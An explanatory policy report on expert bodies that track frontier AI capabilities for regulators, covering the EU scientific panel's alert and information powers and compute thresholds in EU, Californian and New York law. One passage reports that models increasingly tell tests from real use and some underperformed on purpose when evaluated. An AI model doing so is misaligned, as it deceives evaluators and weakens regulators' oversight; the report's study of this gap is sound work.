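# Expert advisory bodies that monitor frontier AI capabilities for regulators

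## Why AI regulators ask outside experts to watch capabilities

Expert advisory bodies on frontier AI are groups of specialists who tell governments what the most capable AI models can do and what the next ones may be able to do. The European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and the United Nations each have some version of one. These bodies differ a good deal in whom they advise and what they can demand, and most do not advise a regulator. They all do capability monitoring, which means tracking what AI models can do over time, closely enough that officials can act before a dangerous ability is in wide use.

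A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving such models before use, applies the term to any model that is generally capable and near the state of the art. An unchanged model can therefore stop being a frontier model as more capable ones appear.

The EU AI Act's *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory notes that precede the law's articles, also describes a threshold that changes as AI advances. The Act covers "general-purpose AI models", which can do a wide range of tasks and which companies can build into many products. It puts extra duties on those with "systemic risk", a large-scale risk that comes from the most capable of them. A model falls into that group if its capabilities match or exceed those on record for the most advanced models. The European Commission therefore expects the group to change with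 the state of the art. To keep applying this definition, a regulator needs someone to measure the capabilities of the most advanced models on an ongoing basis.

### Why a model's abilities are hard to predict

Developers train a language model by having it predict text, and they track its progress by its loss, which is roughly how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Loss behaves well. It falls along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law, as the model and its training data grow. The usual form is

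L(p, d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

where p is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and d is the amount of training data. The Greek letters are constants that researchers fit to smaller training runs, and ε is the loss that no amount of scale removes. A developer can therefore train a series of small models, fit the curve and estimate the loss of a large one. This takes care. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, recovered the curve from models starting at only 4 million parameters, but they needed a very thorough search over training settings. With 16 settings per model size they could not estimate the law reliably; with 256 they could.

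Regulators, though, want to know whether a model can break into a computer network or help someone make a pathogen, which is much harder to predict than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 test tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the rest, as models got better at predicting text, scores fell, rose before falling, stayed flat before jumping, showed no trend, or were too noisy to interpret. Sudden jumps are especially hard to warn about. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that smaller models all perform alike on such tasks, which leaves no trend to extrapolate.

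The experimental set-up mattered too. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores from one research group's models followed a clean trend, while scores from another's went up and down. Much of the data came from models of a billion parameters or fewer, far below the frontier, so the 39% figure is not an estimate of how predictable frontier models are. The paper also leaves open the possibility that better methods will remove some of the difficulty. Still, the results show that a smooth loss curve is little guarantee that any particular ability will improve predictably.

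After the main training run, developers refine a model with further training, and they can let it use more computing power on each answer. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which this further training shifted performance substantially with no change in the computing power used for the main run. Two models whose main runs used similar amounts of computing power may therefore differ a lot in use.

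Testing the finished model answers only some of these questions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in real use. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some have performed below their ability when evaluated. Testers also cannot anticipate every way people will use a model.

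Predictions based on older models can miss a sudden jump in capability, which is when a regulator would most want them to be right. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tried out a method for tests that have become too easy to separate the best models by score. Judges compare the models' written-out work in pairs, and the comparisons are used to predict the abilities of models about half a year newer. The method worked fairly well overall, but the judges underestimated the mathematical skill of the reasoning models of early 2025, which improved sharply on earlier models.

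Dangerous abilities can arise unnoticed during a model's development and again after its release, which *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) calls the "unexpected capabilities problem". Recital 111 of the EU AI Act also acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

### What developers know and regulators do not

Developers share much of this uncertainty, but they still see far more than anyone else. They know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues report that developers keep much of this information to themselves. Some of the reasons are good, such as security and protecting trade secrets. Outsiders also cannot check developers' claims by repeating the work, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

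The models that most need monitoring may not be available to the public. Leading companies have more capable models internally, which they use for their own software and research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that these internal models don't generate the user reports, outside research and press coverage that released models do. Regulators therefore cannot find out independently which internal systems exist or what they can do. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols before testing starts. They see a circular problem in AI, because regulators need information to oversee companies but could only compel companies to provide it through oversight.

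Appointing outside experts does not by itself give a regulator access to a company's internal test results. A professor on an advisory panel has no more right to see them than any other member of the public, unless a law grants one. But the professor can read the evidence once it arrives and notice what is missing.

Governments have trouble hiring people who can monitor frontier AI capabilities. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from a think tank that supports the Trump administration, puts the 2025 ceiling on ordinary federal salaries at $195,200 and the median pay of software engineers in the AI industry at over $500,000. The brief argues for more funding and may overstate the gap, but even a somewhat smaller gap would be large. Regulators use outside panels partly to get expert help without being bound by government pay scales.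 According to the European Commission, most members of the EU's scientific panel work in academia.

Regulators may come to need outside experts more than they did. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that regulators once had a good view of where risk came from, because capability rose predictably with computing power, which is easy to target. If progress comes increasingly from other sources, one remaining option is for regulators to build more capacity of their own.

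### Standing bodies and four ways to arrange them

The UK government, in its *Review of the code of practice for scientific advisory committees and councils*, treats scientific advisory committees as sources of independent expert advice for officials, who make the decisions. A *standing* body has a continuing mandate and fixed terms of office, while an ad hoc group answers one question or writes one report. Piotrowski, writing on the science news site SciDev.Net, says ad hoc groups disband once they have delivered their advice, which leaves no one accountable for it. In AI, the best systems improve from month to month and a major law takes years, so a single report is soon out of date, but waiting for firm evidence can leave too little time to act (the "evidence dilemma").

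Governments have arranged this work in four main ways.

The first arrangement is a panel attached to a regulator, the EU's scientific panel. It has up to 60 independent experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. They advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, and can send it formal warnings. Of the four arrangements, only this one is an advisory body to an AI regulator in the strict sense.

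A technical institute inside government, by contrast, employs its own researchers to test models. The UK's AI Security Institute is the best-known example. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce and works with AI companies through voluntary agreements. Neither institute enforces rules on the companies whose models it tests.

International assessment panels review the science for all governments at once. The UN's panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and plan regular assessments (UN, 2026). The International AI Safety Report, which governments initiated at a 2023 summit in the UK, does similar work on a narrower range of risks. It makes no specific policy recommendations, and regulators are not required to read it.

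The last arrangement is a committee inside a ministry that advises the ministry on its own work. Germany has many of these in fields other than AI. Sustainable Governance Indicators' *Recourse to Scientific Knowledge* describes their members as academics with considerable freedom to choose their own subjects. The example in AI is a committee at the Pentagon, which advises a military department that uses AI but has no mandate to regulate AI developers.

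This report compares the EU panel with bodies that do a different job mainly because the panel is so new. The Commission appointed its members in June 2026, so most of the evidence on whether experts can track AI capabilities, and how far ahead they can see, has to come from the institutes and the assessments. Some of these bodies also share members. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. At least two others who helped write the Report, Maksym Andriushchenko and Charlotte Stix, are also on the EU panel. Because of this overlap, agreement among these bodies is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had no members in common.

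### How experts monitor capabilities

Seven methods recur across these bodies. They differ most usefully in how early they can give a warning.

Compute can be tracked before anyone has tested a model, and sometimes before the model exists. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A common estimate, which Lourie and colleagues also use, is 6 × p × d, where p is the number of parameters and d is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens uses about 10^25 FLOP, the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Compute is only a stand-in for ability, for the reasons given above.

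Trend extrapolation fits a line to past measurements and extends it, assuming the trend will continue. One popular measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured in the hours a human expert would need. Its doubling time indicates the speed of progress.

In expert elicitation, researchers use a fixed procedure to collect specialists' judgements, usually as probabilities. In the Delphi method, for example, a panel answers a series of questionnaires designed to build consensus. Researchers can use elicitation to study questions on which no data exist yet, but the accuracy of the answers depends on the experts' foresight.

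Weak-signal scanning, or horizon scanning, is the systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, uses it to identify new developments that may need scientific analysis in future. The America First Policy Institute claims that a small office watching compute trends would have foreseen the AI industry's electricity shortage years in advance. That may be true, but the claim is made in hindsight about a trend that did continue.

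Capability evaluation needs a finished or nearly finished model. Testers give the model a fixed set of tasks, or have specialists probe it for dangerous skills and ways around its safeguards. These tests provide the most direct evidence available, but failing to find an ability does not prove that the model lacks it.

Literature synthesis gathers and weighs what others have published. It can cover far more than any single test, but it introduces a delay. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 drew on evidence from before December 2025, and much of the underlying research was older than that.

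Analysts study incidents to learn about a model's abilities or its developer's controls, but they can do this only if they hear about the incident. Kwon and Casper list reporting deadlines of 15 days under California's frontier AI law and 72 hours under New York's.

### Four things "mandatory" can mean

People who call for mandatory monitoring of AI may have quite different laws in mind. Four duties are worth keeping apart, and each binds someone different:

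- *Duty to maintain*: the government must keep an expert body in being.
- *Duty to report*: the body must scan for new developments and report on them at set intervals.
- *Duty to respond*: the regulator must answer the body's findings.
- *Duty to supply*: companies must give the body or the regulator the information it needs.

A legislature can require that an expert body be maintained, require it to report, or empower it to raise the alarm, and can enact any one of these without the others. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 68 Scientific panel of independent experts*, the Commission "shall" provide for the panel, so it has a duty to maintain one. CAISI has no such statutory basis, so a later administration could redirect or close it far more easily. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to authorise the centre and give it a duty to report quarterly on the state of AI development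 and competition. A power to raise the alarm is weaker than a duty, because a body with only the power may stay silent without breaking any rule.

A duty to respond can be slight, such as a written reply with reasons, or it can require the regulator to open an investigation. Its strength depends largely on how much discretion the regulator keeps. For instance, the EU panel can ask the AI Office to formally demand documents from a developer, but the office may refuse, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

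A duty to supply information matters most for what developers know and regulators do not. California and New York both require developers to report on risks from the internal use of their models. Kwon and Casper object that these reports are summaries without the underlying test data, and that neither law provides for independent verification. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes fuller reports that cover what the internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge of them. The America First Policy Institute prefers that companies report to CAISI voluntarily and in confidence. Companies might well be more candid on those terms, but they could also stop reporting once they had bad news to share.

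## The EU scientific panel and its power to issue alerts

The EU's scientific panel can send the AI Office a formal warning about a particular model, called a qualified alert. The office then has two weeks to decide what to do. In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) counted the panel among Europe's most influential bodies in digital policy. Zenner advises a member of the European Parliament and was writing before the panel had any members. The description fits the panel's powers on paper, but most of them work only if the AI Office agrees. The rules on pay and access to data also suit a body that answers the office's questions better than one that monitors models independently.

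The AI Act only outlines these arrangements. *Article 68* lists the panel's tasks, Article 90 covers alerts, and Articles 91 and 92 set out what the European Commission can demand from companies. Most of the working detail is in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025).

### Who sits on the panel

The panel helps the AI Office develop ways of testing what general-purpose models can do. It also advises the office on which models carry systemic risk and warns it about such risks. National authorities that police AI products can also ask for the panel's help, if the AI Office considers the request necessary and proportionate.

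The European Commission chose the panel's members from people who answered a public call. Its *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) asked for a PhD or equivalent experience, and for proven expertise in at least one of eight areas. One area was the measurement of training compute. Another was model evaluation, which included forecasting AI capabilities, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. Forecasters could qualify, but the call did not guarantee that the panel would include one.

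At least four-fifths of the panel's members must be nationals of countries in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Each of these 30 countries should have at least one member, and none may have more than three. The Commission can leave a country out if no suitable candidate applies, or if including one would leave gaps in the panel's expertise. Of the 60 people on the Commission's list, 49 come from these countries, one more than the minimum. Every country except Liechtenstein has a member, and seven have the full three. The 11 members from elsewhere include two Americans, two Britons, two Canadians and one Chinese national. Giving 29 countries one place each takes up nearly half the panel, but it is hard to judge whether this reduced the panel's expertise without knowing who applied.

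During their term, members may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one, if that could affect their independence. The Act's definition of "provider" includes any organisation, however small, that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. The rule does not apply to past work, so someone who left an AI company shortly before applying may join but must declare the job. The declaration form covers the past five years of employment, advisory work and research funding, and current investments of more than €10,000 in any one relevant company. It also covers patents, past testimony and the interests of spouses, parents and children.

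Commission staff decide whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, they can reject the candidate, or appoint them but keep them out of certain meetings, drafting work and votes. The Commission publishes the declarations of everyone it appoints.

The Commission can renew members' two-year terms. It appoints the chair and vice-chair on the panel's recommendation, and the members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly provide the secretariat. The secretariat manages conflicts of interest, and the panel cannot adopt its rules of procedure without the secretariat's agreement. Article 68 forbids members to take instructions from anyone, but the Commission, which they advise, selects them, assigns their tasks, supplies their staff and can dismiss them if they stop meeting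 the conditions on independence or confidentiality.

### How an alert would work

Any members who are worried about a model can start the alert process without a request from the AI Office. If at least three of them want a hearing with outside parties, the chair can ask the secretariat to organise one. But the secretariat must publish the hearing's participants and conclusions, so a hearing is a poor way to look into anything confidential.

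Under Article 90, the panel can issue an alert only if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. An alert on the second ground could lead to the Act's extra duties being applied to a model they do not yet cover.

"Reason to suspect" is a low bar because the panel does not have to prove anything, but "concrete identifiable" is a higher one because the warning has to describe a specific risk from an existing model. Article 90 does not easily cover a conclusion that frontier models in general are becoming harder to oversee, or that next year's models will probably be able to do something dangerous. The members could put either conclusion in an ordinary opinion, which they can also write on their own initiative, but the AI Office would have no deadline for responding. This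 is a significant gap for a body that is supposed to help a regulator anticipate risks.

A majority of all members, 31 of 60, must then support the alert, so abstaining or missing the vote has the same effect as voting against it. The panel's rules of procedure must cover voting by "silence procedure", in which members normally consent by not objecting before a deadline. If the panel used this for alerts, a majority would be much easier to reach.

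The alert must give a contact at the company, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and anything else the panel thinks relevant. It doesn't have to include test results. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface that the AI Office provides, and can later correct or withdraw it.

The AI Office must deal with an alert within two weeks of receiving it in complete form. The office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert then does not count as complete until the information arrives, so a cautious office could take considerably longer than two weeks.

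If the office decides to act, it must first inform the European AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. It can then demand documents from the company, evaluate the model or request measures to reduce the risk. A rapporteur (the member who leads a task) and two other panel members advise the Commission on the measures. In urgent cases, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to keep a model off the market temporarily if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act.

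The office can also close the alert without acting, and the 2025 regulation does not require it to explain why. This is odd, because the regulation does require it to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for documents, which is usually a less serious matter. The office also does not have to tell the Board about an alert it closes this way.

Under the Act's articles, the panel "may" send an alert and the Commission "may" use its powers. An alert guarantees only a decision by the AI Office. Recital 163 makes alerts sound stronger, describing them as warnings "which trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but recitals are not binding.

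The most useful result an alert could have is probably an evaluation. Article 92 allows the AI Office to test a model to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert. As worded, this power covers only models that already count as having systemic risk. If the panel were worried about any other model, the Commission might have to classify it first, or find grounds to check whether the company was complying with the Act.

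When the Commission evaluates a model, the 2026 regulation allows it to demand the model's source code, its weights (the numbers learned in training) and access to the computers that host it. Evaluators can get access to everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer cannot record what the evaluators try. These rules have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

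The Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators directly, but it has to find other experts through a call or a procurement procedure. It must take into account any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The company may object to an evaluator if it has reasons to doubt that person's expertise or independence. A panel member who becomes an evaluator may have to give up a task for the panel if the Commission thinks the two jobs would conflict.

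### How the panel gets information from a company

The panel has much weaker access to information in its advisory role. It cannot itself demand anything from a company and has to ask the Commission to do so under Article 91. The AI Office has more control over this process than over an alert.

Only a rapporteur can request documents, and the Commission appoints rapporteurs after consulting the chair. Members who start looking into a model on their own initiative therefore need the Commission to appoint one of them first. At least a third of the panel, 20 of 60, must then authorise the request. The rapporteur has to show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than the task requires. Both are hard to show when the purpose is to find out whether there is a problem.

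The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete request, and it weighs the panel's need for the information against the protection of the company's trade secrets. If the office agrees to the request, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which then writes to the company. The company must answer and can be fined for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The office regularly reports to the Board on the requests it receives and what it decides.

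Only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, may see the company's answer, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use the information only for the stated purpose and explain how the group will keep it safe. Even then, the AI Office can refuse access if it foresees a security or confidentiality risk.

An alert needs votes from 31 panel members, but normally only three could have read the company's documents. The rest would have to rely on those three members' account of them, and the regulation does not settle how much the three may pass on.

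The panel can also put questions to companies less formally. After a special meeting on 9 October 2026, it contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. This is presumably quicker than the formal procedure when the panel and the office want to know the same things. The formal procedure matters when they disagree, in which case the office decides.

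### Unpaid scanning

The Commission pays members only when they act as rapporteur or contributor on a task that the AI Office has requested. It refunds their travel, and in some cases their living costs, for other panel business. A member who scans for new risks or drafts an alert on their own initiative does so for free.

This may matter less than it seems. Most members work in academia, where unpaid reviewing and committee work are normal. Others work for research or civil society organisations, some of which may already pay them to study the same questions. The sixty members will also notice a lot in their ordinary work.

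Turning a suspicion into a document that 31 colleagues will support is harder than noticing a possible problem, and the members doing it probably cannot see the company's data. Scanning is unpaid and no member has the job of checking each important new model, so coverage depends on who has time. It will also tend to follow the interests of members and their employers, which may not match where the risks are greatest.

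The panel has no duty to publish regular assessments of what frontier models can do.

The AI Office could fix much of this without new legislation. Article 68 introduces its list of tasks with "in particular", so the list is not complete, and a quarterly scan of new models would probably qualify as a task. The office could request a scan and pay a rapporteur and two contributors to produce it. But the office would then decide what the scan covered, and members who wanted to investigate anything else would still have to do so unpaid.

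### The panel's first six months

The Commission was slow to set up the panel. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) announced a call for members that ran from 16 June to 14 September 2025. The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August, while the call was still open. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) dates the appointments to 1 June 2026, so nobody could have issued an alert during the first ten months of the rules.

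The delay probably did less harm than this suggests. According to Stan (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), the Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models only on 2 August 2026. If the panel had sent an alert before then, the AI Office could not have forced a company to give access to its model. Still, an earlier start would have given the members time to agree on how to work before the powers took effect.

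By late November the panel had held two regular meetings and a special meeting in October. On 23 November members met in person for the first time. The AI Office told them about its first enforcement actions and where it wanted scientific advice, and invited them to suggest other topics. They then discussed the scope of their first work, which the European Commission divides into five areas: model evaluation, cyber risk, loss of control, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats, and harmful manipulation combined with socio-technical risks.

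The Commission asked for both forecasting and compute measurement in its call, but neither is a separate area for the panel. The panel may still take up forecasting as part of its work on evaluations, where the Commission had placed it in the call.

The panel has published little so far. The secretariat must publish the panel's rules of procedure and opinions without undue delay, except for confidential material. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, includes neither. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Advisory Forum, a separate body for industry, civil society and academia that the Commission appointed on the same day, adopted its rules of procedure on 16 November.

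Neither that page nor the Commission's account of the 23 November meeting mentions a qualified alert. This is only weak evidence that the panel has not issued one, because the duty to publish covers "opinions or recommendations" and does not name alerts. If the AI Office had received an alert and closed it, people outside the Commission and the panel might well not know.

### Who follows the models day to day

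Under Recital 163, the panel supports the AI Office's monitoring, and the office's own staff do the regular work. Stan counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models at the end of July 2026. According to Uuk, the office presented a review of recent AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Advisory Forum in November, and the AI Board discussed a similar review two days later. These reviews are the closest to a regular report on capabilities among the EU activities on record.

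The AI Office also pays for outside help. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender in six lots. Five each cover one risk: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks. The sixth is for software to test AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. These subjects match the panel's five work areas almost exactly, which suggests that the panel has begun with the AI Office's existing priorities.

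Contractors on the risk lots run workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and at what point the risk becomes too high. They also continuously monitor the risk their lot covers. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, calls for regular briefings on new models, risks and incidents to complement the office's own monitoring. The AI Office therefore pays contractors for much of the continuous scanning that panel members would otherwise have to do unpaid. The notice also calls for new evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission, which prevents developers from training their models on the questions.

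In the CBRN lot, for example, the winning consortium is led by FAR.AI and includes SecureBio (2026), which develops biological threat evaluations, as well as SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. Over three years, SecureBio will adapt existing tests for the Commission, including its own Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones where it finds gaps. It will also measure how human experts do on the tests, for comparison with models' scores. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* lists assessments of frontier models among the consortium's deliverables, so its job includes testing as well as advice. Technopolis Group, which earlier helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose AI, is doing similar work on sociotechnical risks.

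Working for one of these contractors would not in itself break the panel's independence rule, because the rule concerns AI providers. A panel member who did so would have to declare the job, and the Commission would then judge whether it conflicted with a given task.

If all the contracts run for three years, as SecureBio's does, the tender comes to about €3 million a year for six lots, which is small for the job and a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a single leading model. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Uuk also summarises a November open letter to EU leaders in which three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers made a related complaint. They argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers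 declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, for example on how much compute a developer has used and how its models did in evaluations.

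## Reviewing compute thresholds in EU and Californian law

Under EU law, which developers face the strictest duties depends partly on how much computing power they used to train a model. California and New York also use a compute threshold, set ten times higher than the EU's. These thresholds go out of date as developers build larger models and find ways to train them with less computing power. The European Commission can change the EU threshold itself but has no deadline for reviewing it. California requires a review every year, but the officials who conduct it can only recommend changes.

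### Why laws count operations

Legislators care about what a model can do, but tests come late in its development. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the usual reasons for counting the operations used in training instead. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, and outsiders can check it without seeing many trade secrets. The number also rises with cost, so the duties fall on companies that can afford them. It is a rougher guide to ability, although it predicts a model's average score across many tasks better than its score on any one of them.

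The common estimate of six operations for each of a model's N parameters on each of its D training tokens can be written

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four. For models that use only part of their parameters on each token, N counts only the part in use.

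Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of California's. A more detailed calculation, which accounts for the long texts in part of the training data, gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the simple formula is about 6% off.

A second method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, each chip's top speed, the training time and the share of top speed the chips reach. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of top speed, which is in the normal range, training would have taken about 67 days. That is plausible, since leading training runs usually last two to four months. Where developers had published enough information to use both methods, Erben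 and colleagues found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The choice of method could therefore decide whether the law applies to a model near a threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean.

### The EU presumption

The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the rule as it stood on 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus amendments. A model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes this of any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can contest the presumption.

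The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high impact capabilities. The criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 13*, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the compute used. The Commission must also consider how many businesses and individuals use the model. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) examine this criterion for the Joint Research Centre in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. Including it makes sense because a fault in a model with moderate abilities can still do a lot of harm if enough people depend on the model.

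Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act changes details of a law without a full legislative procedure. The word "shall" suggests a duty, but the Commission judges when a change is necessary, and the article sets no date for considering one. Article 51 mentions the panel only in connection with designation. The panel could write an opinion on the threshold, but the article does not oblige the Commission to ask for one.

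The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said the AI Office would continuously monitor developments so that the threshold would still single out the most advanced models. At that time, training a model at the threshold cost an estimated tens of millions of euros.

### A proposal to raise the EU threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. Their study was one of six on classifying models that the European Commission (2025) published to inform its work on the Act, and it does not represent the Commission's position. The threshold was unchanged nine months later.

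Their main reason for the higher figure is the regulator's capacity. They think a compute threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which the AI Office could examine properly. The current threshold also covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

Erben and colleagues also discuss setting the threshold automatically at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. In mid-2025, the largest run listed by the research organisation Epoch AI was xAI's Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. This rule would have set the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half the figure they recommend. It would also make planning harder for developers, and a leading company could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose.

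Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to find the newest and most capable models should rise as training runs grow, and the compute used for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. One meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability should fall, because developers need less compute to reach the same ability each year. The Act defines high impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which fits the first purpose better. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen does not become harmless because newer models are better at it. Erben and colleagues reply that society may adapt, for example by using other AI models for defence. That seems more likely for some risks than for others, and a single compute threshold cannot distinguish between them.

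### California's yearly review

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The Californian definition counts "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU article mentions only floating-point ones. On a literal reading, a model trained largely with integer arithmetic could be above California's threshold and below the EU's. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those that also had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous year.

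California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires the Department of Technology to "assess recent evidence and developments" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must then recommend to the Legislature "whether and how to update" the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The Legislature has no duty to respond. The department cannot change the definitions itself, so any new threshold requires a new law.

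The section also tells the department what to consider:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them
- how simple the definition is to apply
- whether outsiders can verify that it applies

The last three favour compute over most alternatives. A definition based on test results would probably follow ability more closely, but a developer could not apply it before training, and outsiders would need access to the model to check it. The department must also keep the definitions in line with technological developments and the scientific literature, so it would be hard for it to ignore evidence that compute has become a worse guide to ability. It is still more likely to recommend a new threshold than a new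 kind of measure.

The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026. In August, the State of California's page *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, which tracks reports owed to the Legislature, listed no review as filed. Section 22757.14 requires the department to hear from academics but does not give it a standing expert panel, so the quality of the review will depend heavily on the department's staff and on who chose to comment.

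The definitions may soon matter more. On 18 November 2026, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If those standards apply to the same group of developers, an outdated threshold will become a more serious mistake.

### New York's broader but looser duty

New York's RAISE Act has the same 10^26 threshold and revenue test. The legislature rewrote it in 2026 to match California's law more closely, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

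A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services must report every year from 1 January 2028. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires each report to include relevant developments and "recommended updates to this article, if any". The office can propose changes to any part of the law, while California's department has to report only on three definitions. But "if any" allows the office to say nothing about the threshold, and its first report is due a year after California's. The office can make rules to implement the law, but the text does not expressly let it change the threshold. Large developers must pay the office's running costs.

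Congress could make both reviews pointless, since it is considering bills that would override state AI laws.

### How many models the thresholds cover

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, have estimates above 10^26. Another eight have no numerical estimate. The list stops around mid-2025, so the current totals are certainly higher.

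Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. Where a developer had published too little, it often estimated compute from the model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, whose compute was known to be 7.9 × 10^24, this method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models were also above the threshold.

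Forecasts vary even more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues projected counts for three dates up to August 2026, with ranges running from 25 to 2,007 models. For the higher threshold, Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

If this last projection is right, California's threshold will cover about as many models at its first review as the EU's did in mid-2025. A threshold of 10^26 would also already be too low for the EU, if the aim is to cover only 10 to 20 models. A recommendation from 2025 would have gone out of date before the Commission acted on it, which is a good argument for reviewing the threshold often.

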